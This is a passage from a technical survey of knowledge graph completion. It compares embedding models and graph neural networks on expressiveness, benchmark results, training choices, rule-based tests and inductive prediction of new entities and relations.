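With less data, the models fell behind logical inference. Trouillon and colleagues trained them on five relations at once and compared them with a program that applied the correct rules. ComplEx matched the program when trained on 80% of the cells, and it was the most robust model down to 20%. At 10%, RESCAL did best if it had at most 30 coordinates, but even the best models scored ten points lower than the program in average precision. The five relations were random and unrelated, so a model could not use one to learn about another, as it often can in a real graph.

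A second set of tests used five artificial families of 23 people over three generations, with 17 relations such as aunt, cousin and grandson. Four of the relations (mother, father, son and daughter) are enough to derive the other 13. Trained on a random 80% of all facts, ComplEx and RESCAL predicted the rest almost perfectly.

Trouillon and colleagues then trained the models on four complete families, the four basic relations of the fifth family, and a varying share of that family's other facts. With a tenth of those facts, RESCAL still reached an average precision of at least 0.9 if its dimension was small. With none of them, every model failed, although the basic relations determine all the answers. As in the two-family example, the models failed because no training fact links the vectors of the fifth family to those of the other four.

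These results cover only models with at most 50 coordinates and no reciprocal relations. A year later, Lacroix and colleagues greatly improved CP by adding reciprocal relations, so CP probably failed here because of how it was usually trained at the time. Reciprocal relations would not help with the fifth family, because they add no link between families.

### Expressive and inexpressive models on the standard benchmarks

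In 2020 Abboud and colleagues compared BoxE with the best published results for other models, leaving out models with 2,000 or more coordinates. The table gives the test MRR, using the better result where they listed a model with two kinds of negative sampling.

| Model | Fully expressive | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | no | 0.332 | 0.228 | – |
| RotatE | no | 0.338 | 0.476 | 0.495 |
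| DistMult | no | 0.343 | 0.452 | 0.34 |
| BoxE | yes | 0.337 | 0.451 | 0.567 |
| ComplEx | yes | 0.348 | 0.475 | 0.36 |
| TuckER | yes | 0.358 | 0.470 | 0.529 |

On FB15k-237, the fully expressive models average 0.348 and the others 0.338. TransE is 0.005 behind BoxE, and DistMult, which gives a fact and its reverse the same score, is ahead of BoxE. The treatment of negatives made a larger difference. RotatE scored 0.297 with ordinary negative sampling and 0.338 when training gave more weight to the corrupted facts that the model scored as plausible. The fully expressive models have at most 1,000 coordinates, far below the size at which the proofs guarantee a fit.

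The patterns BoxE can capture do not predict its scores well either. FB15k-237 contains several composition patterns, which RotatE can capture individually and BoxE cannot capture at all, yet the two models score about the same on it. Abboud and colleagues took this as a sign that BoxE can handle compositions in practice without capturing them. On WN18RR, RotatE scores 0.025 higher than BoxE, helped by its mistaken treatment of composed symmetric relations, but only 0.001 higher than ComplEx.

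TransE's low MRR on WN18RR looks like the effect of a missing pattern. TransE ranked the correct answer in the top ten for 52% of the queries, close to BoxE's 54%, but its MRR is only half of BoxE's. Symmetric relations may explain this. If TransE represents such a relation by a shift close to zero, the entity nearest to the shifted query word is the word itself. The correct answer then ranks second at best, so its reciprocal rank is at most one half.

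BoxE's lead is clearest on YAGO3-10, where ComplEx scores only 0.36. But Lacroix and colleagues had already reached 0.58 with ComplEx by using reciprocal relations and more coordinates than this comparison allowed.

Abboud and colleagues also tested models on facts that link up to six entities. m-CP, an extension of CP, can store any set of facts by the lookup-table construction, but m-DistMult, an extension of DistMult, cannot. All models had 200 coordinates. On the two datasets, m-CP had an MRR of 0.392 and 0.752, m-DistMult had 0.460 and 0.784, and BoxE had the highest, 0.560 and 0.844. m-DistMult generalised better than the closely related m-CP despite being less expressive, probably because it uses the same vector for an entity in every position in a fact.

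### Old models with new training

Published comparisons like this one mix differences between models with differences in how carefully researchers trained them. Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla (2020), in *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!*, retrained five models under common conditions. They varied how they generated negatives, the loss function, the penalty on long vectors, the optimiser, the starting values, the use of reciprocal relations and the dimension (128, 256 or 512). For each dataset, they tried about 230 settings per model, but only 80 for TransE, which works with fewer combinations of loss and negatives. They then trained the best setting five times and kept the run that did best on the validation set.

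The table compares the first MRR that anyone reported for each model with the result after retuning.

| Model | FB15k-237, first | FB15k-237, retuned | WN18RR, first | WN18RR, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 0.270 | 0.357 | 0.420 | 0.467 |
| TransE | 0.294 | 0.313 | 0.226 | 0.228 |
| DistMult | 0.241 | 0.343 | 0.430 | 0.452 |
| ComplEx | 0.247 | 0.348 | 0.440 | 0.475 |
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.339 | 0.430 | 0.442 |

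On FB15k-237, retuning halved the gap between the best and worst models and changed their ranking. ConvE fell from first to fourth and TransE from second to last, while RESCAL, from 2011, rose to first. RESCAL's score of 0.357 is nearly the same as the 0.358 of TuckER, from 2019. Better training raised DistMult's score by 0.102, about twenty times the 0.005 difference between DistMult and ComplEx after retuning.

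Ruffinelli and colleagues concluded that training methods may account for a substantial part of the progress in the field. Several choices changed between the two columns, so the table does not show which of them helped. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) reports that the loss function affects MRR more than the embedding dimension does. The best settings vary with the combination of model and graph, and well-tuned models perform similarly, though TransE usually does worse.

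The most recent reassessment, by Méroué and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. They trained each model twenty times, taking most of their settings from the search by Ruffinelli and colleagues. On FB15k-237, the five models finished in nearly the same order with nearly the same scores. On WN18RR, all the scores in this comparison rose, for example from 0.475 to 0.51 for ComplEx, but only because Méroué and colleagues had dropped 210 of the 3,134 test facts that mention entities absent from training. If a model scored about zero on those facts, leaving them out multiplies its average by 1.07, which raises 0.475 to 0.51. This increase is larger than the gap between RotatE and BoxE that the patterns were supposed to explain.

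The third benchmark was CoDEx-S, which comes from Wikidata. On it, ComplEx had an average MRR of 0.46, and DistMult, RotatE and BoxE all had 0.42. RESCAL, the best of these models on FB15k-237, had 0.40, and TransE had 0.35. Some of the settings came from FB15k-237 for lack of better ones, so these differences again reflect both the models and their tuning.

The average scores barely changed between the twenty runs, but the individual predictions did. Méroué and colleagues calculated the MRR of an imaginary "oracle" that picks, for each query, the run that ranks the correct answer highest. On FB15k-237, the oracle raised the MRR of RESCAL from 0.36 to 0.52, TransE from 0.31 to 0.45 and BoxE from 0.35 to 0.42. DistMult and ComplEx both reached 0.46. So even with the same data and settings, the random starting point affects which unseen facts a model gets right, as one would expect if many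 different fits agree with the training facts. But some of the oracle's gain is luck. If a model always narrowed the answer down to ten candidates and ordered them at random, at least one of twenty runs would put the correct one first 88% of the time.

Several runs combined can represent a pattern that no single run can. Méroué and colleagues cite work in which combined TransE models captured symmetry. If two runs place the entities identically but one shifts them by r and the other by −r, the sum of their scores stays the same when head and tail are swapped.

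### Test facts that follow from known rules

When a model misses a fact from a random split, it is hard to say why. It may have failed to learn a rule, or the training set may lack the facts from which the missing one follows. Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, built 37 benchmarks that avoid this ambiguity. Each starts from an existing graph, such as FB15k-237 or WN18RR, and adds facts in three steps:

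1. Fill a pattern with relations from the graph to make rules, and keep those whose conditions hold most often.
2. Apply each rule once and take a random sample of the new facts that it produces.
3. Put 80% of this sample into the training set, together with the whole original graph, and divide the rest between validation and testing.

The training set therefore contains many examples of each rule, as well as the conditions for every test fact. Liu and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, InferWiki, for putting all the conclusions into the test set, so that models never train on a condition and its conclusion together. Their own rules need not make sense (one might state that whoever speaks something is located in it), because the aim is to test whether a model can learn a rule from examples.

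The false facts are just as important. For example, a parent who gave birth to a child is the child's mother, but a model might learn the broader rule that every parent is a mother. It would still get every true test fact right. Random corruption usually pairs the child with a stranger, which both rules reject, so only a false fact pairing a father with his child would reveal the error. Liu and colleagues produce such cases by dropping one or more conditions from a rule, applying the shortened rule and labelling the extra conclusions as false. For rules with one condition, they replace an entity in a true conclusion with another that already occurs in the same position of the same relation.

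The next table shows F1 scores on the benchmarks from FB15k-237. F1 combines the share of accepted facts that are true with the share of true facts that the model accepts. A model that accepts everything gets 67, because half of the test facts are true. AnyBURL is a program that extracts explicit rules from the graph. The triangle rules have three conditions and involve a third entity, while the diamond rules have four conditions and also involve a fourth entity. Bold scores are for patterns that the model cannot capture, according to the comparison by Abboud and colleagues.

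| Model | Symmetry | Inversion | Hierarchy | Composition | Intersection | Triangle | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | **56** | 90 | **90** | 87 | 87 | 92 | 80 |
| RotatE | 93 | 92 | **92** | 89 | 89 | 93 | 85 |
| DistMult | 99 | **83** | 81 | **73** | **86** | 82 | 80 |
| ComplEx | 84 | 81 | 81 | **71** | **82** | 78 | 70 |
| BoxE | 95 | 94 | 95 | **91** | 89 | 85 | 81 |
| AnyBURL | 98 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 88 | 87 | 73 |

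Some of the results agree with the theory. On symmetry, TransE does worse than a model that accepts everything, and DistMult does best among the embedding models. Other results do not fit the theory. RotatE and TransE do well on hierarchies, and BoxE has the best score of any embedding model on composition, the only pattern in the theory that it cannot capture. DistMult beats ComplEx on inversion, although of the two, only ComplEx can capture it.

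On the benchmarks from WN18RR, the results for symmetry are reversed. TransE scores 99, while DistMult, which makes every relation symmetric, scores only 83. On an artificial university graph with 19 rules of several kinds, TransE and RotatE score 98, BoxE 99, DistMult 93 and ComplEx 89. BoxE is the only one of the five proven able to combine many kinds of rule, but it scores only one point higher than TransE and RotatE.

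Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation for RotatE's success with hierarchies. If RotatE gives two relations r₁ and r₂ the same angles, it learns that each implies the other, so it gets every conclusion of the rule "r₁ implies r₂" right. It also makes false predictions about r₁, but these rarely lower its benchmark score, because the false test facts for this pattern are altered conclusions, which concern r₂.

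TransE's success with symmetry on WordNet could come from a shift of zero, which lets the model accept pairs of words that lie close together and reject the rest. The ranking scores fit this explanation. At finding the missing entity, TransE had an MRR of 0.313 on the WordNet symmetry benchmark, about half of RotatE's 0.616, as would happen if the query word itself often ranked first.

To measure the effect of the harder negatives, Liu and colleagues tested eight systems on the same true facts with different false ones. They used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true fact scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Between random corruption and their hardest negatives, the average AUC fell from 90.9% to 85.5% for symmetry and from 96.0% to 85.6% for intersection. TransE's AUC for intersection fell from 98.9% to 87.1%, and BoxE's from 97.5% to 85.3%. This agrees with a 2020 finding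 by Safavi and Koutra, cited by Liu and colleagues, that good models classify randomly corrupted facts almost perfectly.

Liu and colleagues conclude that all systems did significantly worse than on the standard benchmarks. This holds for classification, but ranking scores were lower in some cases and higher in others. RotatE's MRR on the standard FB15k-237 benchmark is about 0.34. On the rule-based versions, it was 0.163 for composition and 0.563 for inversion. On WordNet, it rose from about 0.48 on the standard benchmark to 0.842 for composition. A test fact can be easier to find than an ordinary held-out fact when all its conditions are in the training set.

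AnyBURL outputs its rules explicitly, so Liu and colleagues could check whether it had learned the right ones. It had found at least 95% of the symmetry, inversion and hierarchy rules word for word, but only 34% of the composition rules. It cannot express triangle rules, yet its rules logically implied 99.5% of them, because it had learned shorter and broader ones instead. It would therefore have predicted nearly all the true facts, but from the wrong rules. Rules are harder to read off an embedding model, so testing it on well-chosen false facts is the main way to detect the same mistake.

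In building their benchmarks, Liu and colleagues add only a sample of each rule's conclusions to the graph, up to 200 per rule for FB15k-237. By their description, they check only that a false fact is not listed in the benchmark, so a conclusion left out of the sample can be labelled false. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would then lose points for applying it.

### Impossible facts and merely unknown ones

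Even good negatives leave only two labels, true and false, whereas a knowledge base with general rules allows three answers. Suppose it states that every PhD student is a student, that no student is a professor, and that Alice is a PhD student. That Alice is a student follows from these statements, and that she is a professor contradicts them. Whether she is a teaching assistant remains open. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, define four increasingly strict requirements for a model's scores:

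- **Discrimination:** every statement that follows scores higher than every contradictory one.
- **Logical admissibility:** every contradictory statement scores lower than every other statement, including the open ones.
- **Monotonic logical faithfulness:** in addition, every open statement scores lower than every statement that follows.
- **Probabilistic logical faithfulness:** in addition, the open statements are in order of how many possible worlds they hold in.

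A possible world here is a complete assignment of true and false that is consistent with the knowledge base. For example, two individuals, three classes A, B and C, one relation, and the single rule that every A is a B give 576 possible worlds. The statement "whatever is related to an A is a C" holds in 425 of them, or 74%, so it should score higher than an open statement that holds in half.

Each requirement implies the ones before it. MRR roughly measures only the first, and it does not show how a model treats open statements. These are the statements that matter for discovery, since a new finding is by definition something the knowledge base leaves open. Random negative sampling lowers the scores of open and contradictory statements alike.

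Mashkova and Hoehndorf tested seven models on a small pizza ontology (106 classes) and on part of the Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions (653 classes). Three of the models, ELEmbeddings, EmEL++ and Box2EL, represent classes as balls or boxes and were designed for such logical statements. The table shows the results for statements of the form "every C is a D" in the pizza ontology. The third column gives the AUC for distinguishing entailed statements from contradictory ones. The fourth gives the share of pairs, each with one contradictory and one open statement, in which the contradictory statement scores at least as high as the open one.

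| Model | MRR | Follows vs contradictory (AUC) | Contradictory at least as high as open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.20 | 0.61 | 61% |
| Box2EL | 0.17 | 0.74 | 60% |
| EmEL++ | 0.15 | 0.73 | 49% |
| ELEmbeddings | 0.14 | 0.70 | 48% |
| BoxE | 0.10 | 0.42 | 73% |
| ComplEx | 0.08 | 0.53 | 45% |
| DistMult | 0.05 | 0.52 | 47% |

Random scores would give 0.5 and 50% in the last two columns. TransE has the highest MRR but ranks contradictory statements above open ones more than half the time. BoxE, which captures more patterns than TransE, ComplEx or DistMult, does worse than chance on both tests. On the Gene Ontology, TransE again had the highest MRR, 0.24, but put 48% of pairs in the wrong order. Box2EL had the lowest share of wrongly ordered pairs, 25%, with an MRR of only 0.09. No model met the strictest requirement on any kind of statement.

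The comparison puts the general embedding models at a disadvantage because TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and BoxE accept only two kinds of statement. They could not use the 398 training statements that two classes have no members in common, and many of the contradictions depend on these. The models' mistakes were also rare among their top-ranked answers, where 1% to 6% of the first ten answers to a query about pizzas were contradictory.

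On statements of the form "whatever is both a C and a D is an E", ELEmbeddings and EmEL++ almost always ranked contradictory statements above true ones. Mashkova and Hoehndorf traced this not to the theory but to the published code, which omits the term of the loss function that depends on the size of E.

They then changed only the training negatives, replacing random corruptions with statements that contradict the ontology. This reduced the share of wrongly ordered statements in all 12 combinations of model and statement type that they tried. The reduction ranged from almost nothing to 13 percentage points, and the MRR got worse in half of the combinations. A researcher who chose the training method by MRR would therefore often pick the one that leaves more statements wrongly ordered.

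### What a fair test would need

Comparing DistMult with ComplEx is close to a controlled experiment, because DistMult is ComplEx with all imaginary parts set to zero. In the retuned results, ComplEx's MRR is 0.005 higher than DistMult's on FB15k-237 and 0.023 higher on WN18RR. But the imaginary parts give ComplEx both full expressiveness and the ability to capture antisymmetry and inversion, so the comparison cannot show which of these helps.

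To separate full expressiveness from inductive capacity, experiments need models that have one without the other. CP is fully expressive but cannot enforce symmetry, while RotatE can enforce symmetry but is not fully expressive. On WN18RR, where symmetric relations matter, RotatE did far better than plain CP, but training CP with reciprocal relations almost eliminated the difference. The comparison therefore means little unless every model gets the same training options, the same amount of tuning and several random starts.

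Each test fact should follow from training facts by a rule that has examples in the training data. Test facts that simply reverse training facts, the flaw in FB15k, should be put in a separate category. The false facts should include conclusions of broader rules and of the correct rules applied backwards, but exclude anything that follows from the correct rules. Training scores are also needed to distinguish underfitting from poor generalisation.

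Finally, a test of learned rules should include entities about which the model has little information, as the fifth family did. The standard benchmarks seldom do this. Almost every entity in their test sets also appears in training facts. Méroué and colleagues found 210 test facts in WN18RR containing entities absent from training, and removed them because a model that stores one vector per entity cannot make meaningful predictions about an entity it was not trained on.

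## Representations computed from the graph instead of stored

The 210 test facts that Méroué and colleagues removed illustrate a problem that arises whenever a graph grows. Suppose Ann has a second child, Eli, and someone adds parent(Ann, Eli) to a graph after a model has trained on it. Eli's vector still has its random starting values, so every score that involves him is arbitrary. Full expressiveness does not help, and neither does a region-based model whose relation parameters enforce the right rules, because the rules give sensible results only for entities whose vectors already fit their known facts.

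In the inductive setting, the test facts involve entities, and sometimes relations, that never occurred in training, whereas in the transductive setting all of them occurred in training. Inductive capacity is a separate concept, the range of patterns that a model can capture. BoxE, for example, captures many patterns but works only in the transductive setting. Khani, Hasheminejad and colleagues (2026), in *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, note that adding new entities to models such as TransE, ComplEx and RotatE often requires full retraining.

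A model can instead compute an entity's vector from the facts around it. As a starting point for their model, Khani and colleagues use a list of zeros and ones that records, for each relation, whether the entity occurs as its head and whether it occurs as its tail. On FB15k-237, the list would have 474 entries. Eli's list has a 1 for "tail of parent" and 0 everywhere else, and it can be computed as soon as the graph contains his first fact. But the list is the same for everyone whose only recorded fact is that they have a parent.

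### Passing messages through a family

Graph neural networks compute more detailed vectors in several steps. In each step, the network sends a message from w to v for every fact r(w, v). The message depends on the relation and on w's current vector. The network then combines the messages each entity receives, for example by adding them, and uses the result to update that entity's vector. Training adjusts how the network calculates messages for each relation, and this calculation is the same for all entities.

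Message passing alone does not make a model inductive. RGCN and CompGCN, two early networks for knowledge graphs, usually start from a stored vector for each entity, so they have no vector for Eli. NBFNet, a network inspired by the Bellman–Ford algorithm for finding shortest paths, instead starts with the head of the query marked and all other entities at zero.

Suppose a family graph contains the facts father(Carl, Ann), father(Carl, Bea) and parent(Ann, Dan), and the query is grandfather(Carl, ?). Each entity has a vector of three numbers. A message along father copies the sender's first number into the message's second position, and a message along parent copies the sender's second number into the message's third position. All other entries of a message are 0. In each step, an entity's new vector is its starting vector plus the messages it receives.

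| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Ann | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Bea | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Dan | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

In step 1, Ann and Bea receive Carl's mark. Dan receives a message from Ann, but her second number is still 0. In step 2 her second number is 1, so Dan's third number becomes 1. If the third number is the score, Dan is the only answer. One run scores every candidate, whereas GraIL, an earlier network, extracts and processes a separate piece of the graph for each candidate pair.

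This calculation does not refer to Carl or Dan, so it also works for a family the network has never trained on. If Eli is the father of Fay and Fay is a parent of Gus, the same two steps identify Gus as Eli's grandson. A network that has learned these messages therefore avoids the failure on a fifth family that occurred in every stored-vector model Trouillon and colleagues tested.

Huang, Ceylan and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Link Prediction via Relational Weisfeiler-Leman on Knowledge Graphs*, call this method conditional message passing, because every vector depends on the query's head and relation. Messages travel only from head to tail, so researchers usually add an inverse for each fact, as Lacroix and colleagues did for CP. In CP the inverse facts changed only what the model learned, but Huang and colleagues proved that in conditional message passing they also increase what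 the model can represent.

### Which pairs a model can distinguish

A network of this kind cannot be fully expressive. If the graph lists only father(Carl, Ann) and father(Carl, Bea), nothing distinguishes Ann from Bea except their names, which the network does not use, so it must give both the same score for any query about Carl. Researchers therefore ask which entities, or pairs of entities, a network can distinguish.

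The standard measure is the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a procedure for checking whether two graphs have different structures. It starts by giving every entity the same colour. In each round, two entities that share a colour continue to share one only if they have the same number of incoming facts for each combination of relation and source colour. In the example, the first round gives Carl, who has no incoming facts, a different colour from his daughters, who have one each, while Ann and Bea share a colour in every round.

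The test can miss large differences. Suppose one group of six people forms a ring in which each admires the next, and another group of six forms two such rings of three. Everyone admires one person and has one admirer, so all twelve people keep the same colour. A network that starts all entities from the same vector also gives all twelve the same vector.

Conditional message passing corresponds to a stronger test, which colours pairs of entities instead of single entities. The test starts with one colour for pairs of an entity with itself and another for all other pairs, then updates the colour of (u, v) using the colours of (u, w) for every fact r(w, v). In effect, it marks u and passes the mark along the facts, so the mark returns to u after three steps in a ring of three and after six in a ring of six. Huang and colleagues proved that two pairs with the same colour after T rounds always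 get the same vector from a network with T layers, and that on any given graph some such network gives different vectors to all pairs with different colours.

The next table compares three kinds of model on the graph with two facts about Carl, Ann and Bea. The task is to predict another relation, such as "lives near", for the nine pairs of these people.

| Model | Pairs it can distinguish | Labellings it can fit |
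|---|---|---|
| Stored vectors, fully expressive | all 9 | 512 |
| Conditional message passing | 5 groups | 32 |
| One computed vector per person, then a scoring function | 4 groups | 16 |

The five groups are Carl with himself, Carl with a daughter, a daughter with Carl, a daughter with herself and a daughter with her sister. The model in the last row also merges the final two groups, because Ann and Bea have the same vector. If it predicts that Ann is Bea's sister, it must also predict that Ann is her own sister.

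The number of groups is the VC dimension of the model on this graph, since a model that can score each group freely can fit any labelling of a set with one pair from each. Fewer groups force more generalisation. If the training data show that Carl lives near Ann, conditional message passing must predict that he lives near Bea too. This restriction would help with "has the same surname as" but hurt with "lives near". It weakens as the graph gains facts, because a fact that applies only to Ann, such as having a son, distinguishes her from her sister.

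Storing a different vector for each entity, or starting from random numbers, would also distinguish the sisters. Stored vectors bring back the original problem with new entities. Random numbers avoid this problem but make the predictions vary between runs. *Learning and Inference over Relational Data* (Abboud, 2022) describes the opposite choice, making a model's results independent of how the entities are numbered, as an inductive bias that protects the model from overfitting to an arbitrary order.

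Huang and colleagues also described in logical terms what conditional message passing can express. The conditions are built from the mark on u using "and", "not" and statements of the form "v has at least N incoming facts of relation r from entities w that satisfy a given condition together with u". The grandfather rule is one such condition, and "v has at least two parents who are children of u" is another.

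### Rules that a monotonic network can express

The model in the last row of the table has a more serious problem with compositions. Suppose the graph also contains an exact copy of the family of Carl, Ann, Bea and Dan, with Gus in Dan's place. The model computes the same vector for Dan and Gus, so a scoring function that combines Carl's vector with either one gives grandfather(Carl, Dan) and grandfather(Carl, Gus) the same score.

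Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, determined exactly which rules some of these models express. They restricted the weights to non-negative numbers and used scoring functions that never decrease when values in the entity vectors increase. Such models are called monotonic because adding a fact to the graph never removes a prediction. RESCAL and DistMult can satisfy the condition on scoring functions, but TransE, RotatE and ComplEx cannot. If each entity takes the maximum of its incoming messages, the model is equivalent to a finite set of rules that predict relations between entities x and y. In each rule, some conditions concern only x and its surroundings, others concern only y and its surroundings, and the two sets of conditions share no variables.

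The grandfather rule does not have this form, because the person in the middle must be both a child of x and a parent of z. The model can satisfy it only by satisfying a broader rule, for example that every father is the grandfather of everyone who has a parent.

The restriction nevertheless raised test accuracy on three standard benchmarks whose test entities are new. On the benchmark from FB15k-237, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 91.0% with RESCAL and from 55.6% to 81.9% with DistMult. Yet the unrestricted models had much better precision–recall scores on the validation facts (0.96 against 0.61 for RESCAL). Morris and colleagues suggest that the unrestricted models overfit those facts. The cut-off between true and false was also set on the validation facts and suited the test set badly. With it, the unrestricted RESCAL model accepted 96.5% of the true test facts, but little more than half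 of what it accepted was true. The restriction was also not the only difference between the models, because only the restricted ones were trained with a fifty-fold weight on true facts.

The restriction lowered accuracy by about five points for most scoring functions on benchmarks with known rules added, in the style of Liu and colleagues. The restricted models satisfied about half of the added rules. A high count of satisfied rules can be misleading, because a model that accepts almost every fact as true satisfies almost every rule. On the NELL benchmark, a restricted model with one neural scoring function satisfied 176,836 of the 186,592 possible two-condition rules, but its accuracy was 53%.

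### Relations the model has never seen

NBFNet can handle new entities but not new relations, because it learns separate message parameters for each relation. Knowledge graph foundation models remove this limit by computing relation vectors too. ULTRA, one of the first, builds a second graph whose nodes are the relations. It links two relations if they share an entity, and the type of link depends on whether that entity is the head of both, the tail of both, or the tail of one and the head of the other. In the family, Ann links father to parent because she is the tail of a father fact and the head of a parent fact. ULTRA computes a vector for each relation by message passing on this second graph, then uses these vectors in conditional message passing on the original graph.

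*How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?* (Huang, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that trains on the relations "provide" and "research" and then has to predict that Intel produces semiconductors. If "supply" and "produce" are connected in the test graph as "provide" and "research" were in training, the model can treat the new pair as it treated the old one.

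The drawback is that the model must give the same vector to relations with the same structural role. Suppose Ann likes Bea and dislikes Cora. Bea likes Dan and dislikes Eva, while Cora dislikes Dan and likes Eva. Exchanging "likes" with "dislikes" and Bea with Cora leaves this graph unchanged, so both relations get the same vector, and so do Bea and Cora. Dan and Eva then receive identical messages and the same score as possible friends of Ann. Yet Dan, unlike Eva, is a friend of Ann's friend and an enemy of her enemy. NBFNet could distinguish them if it had been trained on these relations. The 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues proves more generally that, on graphs with a fixed set of relations, NBFNet is strictly more expressive than ULTRA.

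Foundation models can also gain distinguishing power by using larger patterns to link relations. ULTRA uses paths of two facts, and Huang and colleagues proved that adding any pattern of three facts increases its power. They trained versions of their model, MOTIF, on three graphs (FB15k-237, WN18RR and a version of CoDEx) and tested them on 51 others without further training. The average MRR was 0.082 without any patterns, 0.361 with one kind of two-fact path, 0.370 with all of them and 0.378 with three-fact paths as well. ULTRA, which has the same power as the version with all two-fact paths, scored 0.374. The three-fact paths therefore added 0.008, compared with a difference of 0.004 between the two models of equal power.

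The gain was much larger on one small WordNet benchmark, where the models trained from scratch. ULTRA had an MRR of 0.296 and MOTIF 0.684. ULTRA gave the relations nearly identical vectors, but it did not do so when it trained on several graphs. Its failure on the small benchmark may therefore be due as much to the training data as to its limited expressive power.

Zhang, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2025), in *TRIX*, increased the power in another way, by recording which entities two relations share, whereas ULTRA records only how the relations are connected. They proved that TRIX distinguishes strictly more facts than ULTRA, then trained both on three graphs and tested them on 54 others. Without further training on the test graphs, TRIX was better than ULTRA on 34, about equal on 14 and worse on 6.

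*Flock* (Kim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) went furthest. It takes random walks through the graph and replaces the names on each walk with symbols in order of appearance. The walk from Ann through Bea to Dan becomes "1 α 2 α 3", and the walk from Ann through Bea to Eva becomes "1 α 2 β 3", so Dan and Eva now look different. Given long enough walks and a powerful enough network to read them, the model can approximate any scoring of facts that depends only on the structure of the graph. On 220 small graphs built to contain relations with identical roles, Flock got all of them right, while ULTRA, TRIX and MOTIF did no better than guessing, even on the graphs they had trained on.

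| Average MRR over 54 graphs | No further training | After fine-tuning on each graph |
|---|---|---|
| ULTRA | 0.366 | 0.408 |
| TRIX | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Flock | 0.391 | 0.427 |

On average, TRIX scored 0.024 higher than ULTRA before fine-tuning and 0.010 higher after it. Flock is far more expressive than TRIX but scored barely higher before fine-tuning. Some graphs showed larger differences. On Metafam, a graph designed to contain conflicting relations, Flock had about twice the MRR of ULTRA. On the large graphs whose entities the models had seen during fine-tuning, Flock did worse than TRIX, probably because its random walks miss parts of a large graph.

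The gains were bigger when the missing item was the relation. TRIX raised the MRR from 0.724 to 0.792 without fine-tuning, and Flock improved on TRIX by another 11%. However, the three models also differ in the order in which they update their vectors. ULTRA finishes the relation vectors before computing the entity vectors, TRIX alternates between the two, and Flock updates both together. Kim and colleagues attribute Flock's gain on this task to the joint updates.

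Like the models that Kim and Kim criticised, foundation models can infer a connection from a single example. *Graphlets as Building Blocks for Structural Vocabulary in Knowledge Graph Foundation Models* (2026) points out that one shared occurrence is often enough to link two relations in the second graph, which may make the model less robust.

### Extra power that lowers test scores

In some experiments, added expressive power made predictions worse. Huang and colleagues gave their conditional networks a global readout, which adds the sum of all entity vectors to each update. An entity's vector can then depend on entities it has no connection to, which provably lets the network express more conditions. On an artificial task that needs such information, networks with the readout solved the task, while those without it did no better than chance. Huang and colleagues then tested the readout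 on four splits of FB15k-237 with new entities, ranking each correct answer against 50 random false ones.

| Hits@10 | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Split 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No readout | 0.804 | 0.949 | 0.945 | 0.954 |
| Global readout | 0.799 | 0.897 | 0.942 | 0.864 |
| Readout limited to the query relation | 0.835 | 0.959 | 0.953 | 0.960 |

The global readout lowered the score on all four splits, and by 0.09 on the last. A readout that sums only over entities that occur with the query relation raised it on all four. Huang and colleagues suggest that a sum over all entities carries little information about one relation among many. The limited readout did not help on WN18RR, which has only 11 relations.

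There is one theoretical reason to expect such losses. In *Rademacher Meets Colors*, Carrasco and Deberaldini Netto (2025) proved that the number of colour classes in the Weisfeiler–Leman test bounds a network's Rademacher complexity, which measures its ability to fit random labels. More classes therefore mean a weaker guarantee of generalisation. But a weaker guarantee does not imply a higher error, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed with image networks.

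A more informative test comes from ordinary graphs with no named relations. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, generated 3,000 random graphs and labelled each according to whether it had more or fewer cycles of length three and four than the median graph. They trained seven networks, listed here from the least to the most expressive:

| Network | Test accuracy |
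|---|---|
| Plain message passing | 0.849 |
| With counts of 3-cycles | 0.866 |
| With counts of cycles up to length 4 | 0.979 |
| With counts of cycles up to length 7 | 0.966 |
| Subgraph network | 0.862 |
| Local 2-GNN | 0.854 |
| Local folklore 2-GNN | 0.845 |

All seven fitted more than 99% of the training graphs. The last three can distinguish every pair of graphs that the best network can, yet they did about as badly as plain message passing. Plain message passing cannot directly count cycles, but it can tell almost all random graphs apart, which is enough to memorise their labels. The best network had exactly the counts that the labels depended on. Maskey and colleagues also observed that plain message passing already separates all the graphs in widely used benchmarks, so when a more expressive network does better on them, its advantage cannot come from separating more graphs.

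They explain the pattern with a bound on the test error that grows with the distance between training and test graphs. The distance depends on which features the network uses, and features irrelevant to the labels make a test graph look less like any training graph. The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee, because its values were around 10,000 on real datasets and an error rate cannot exceed 1.
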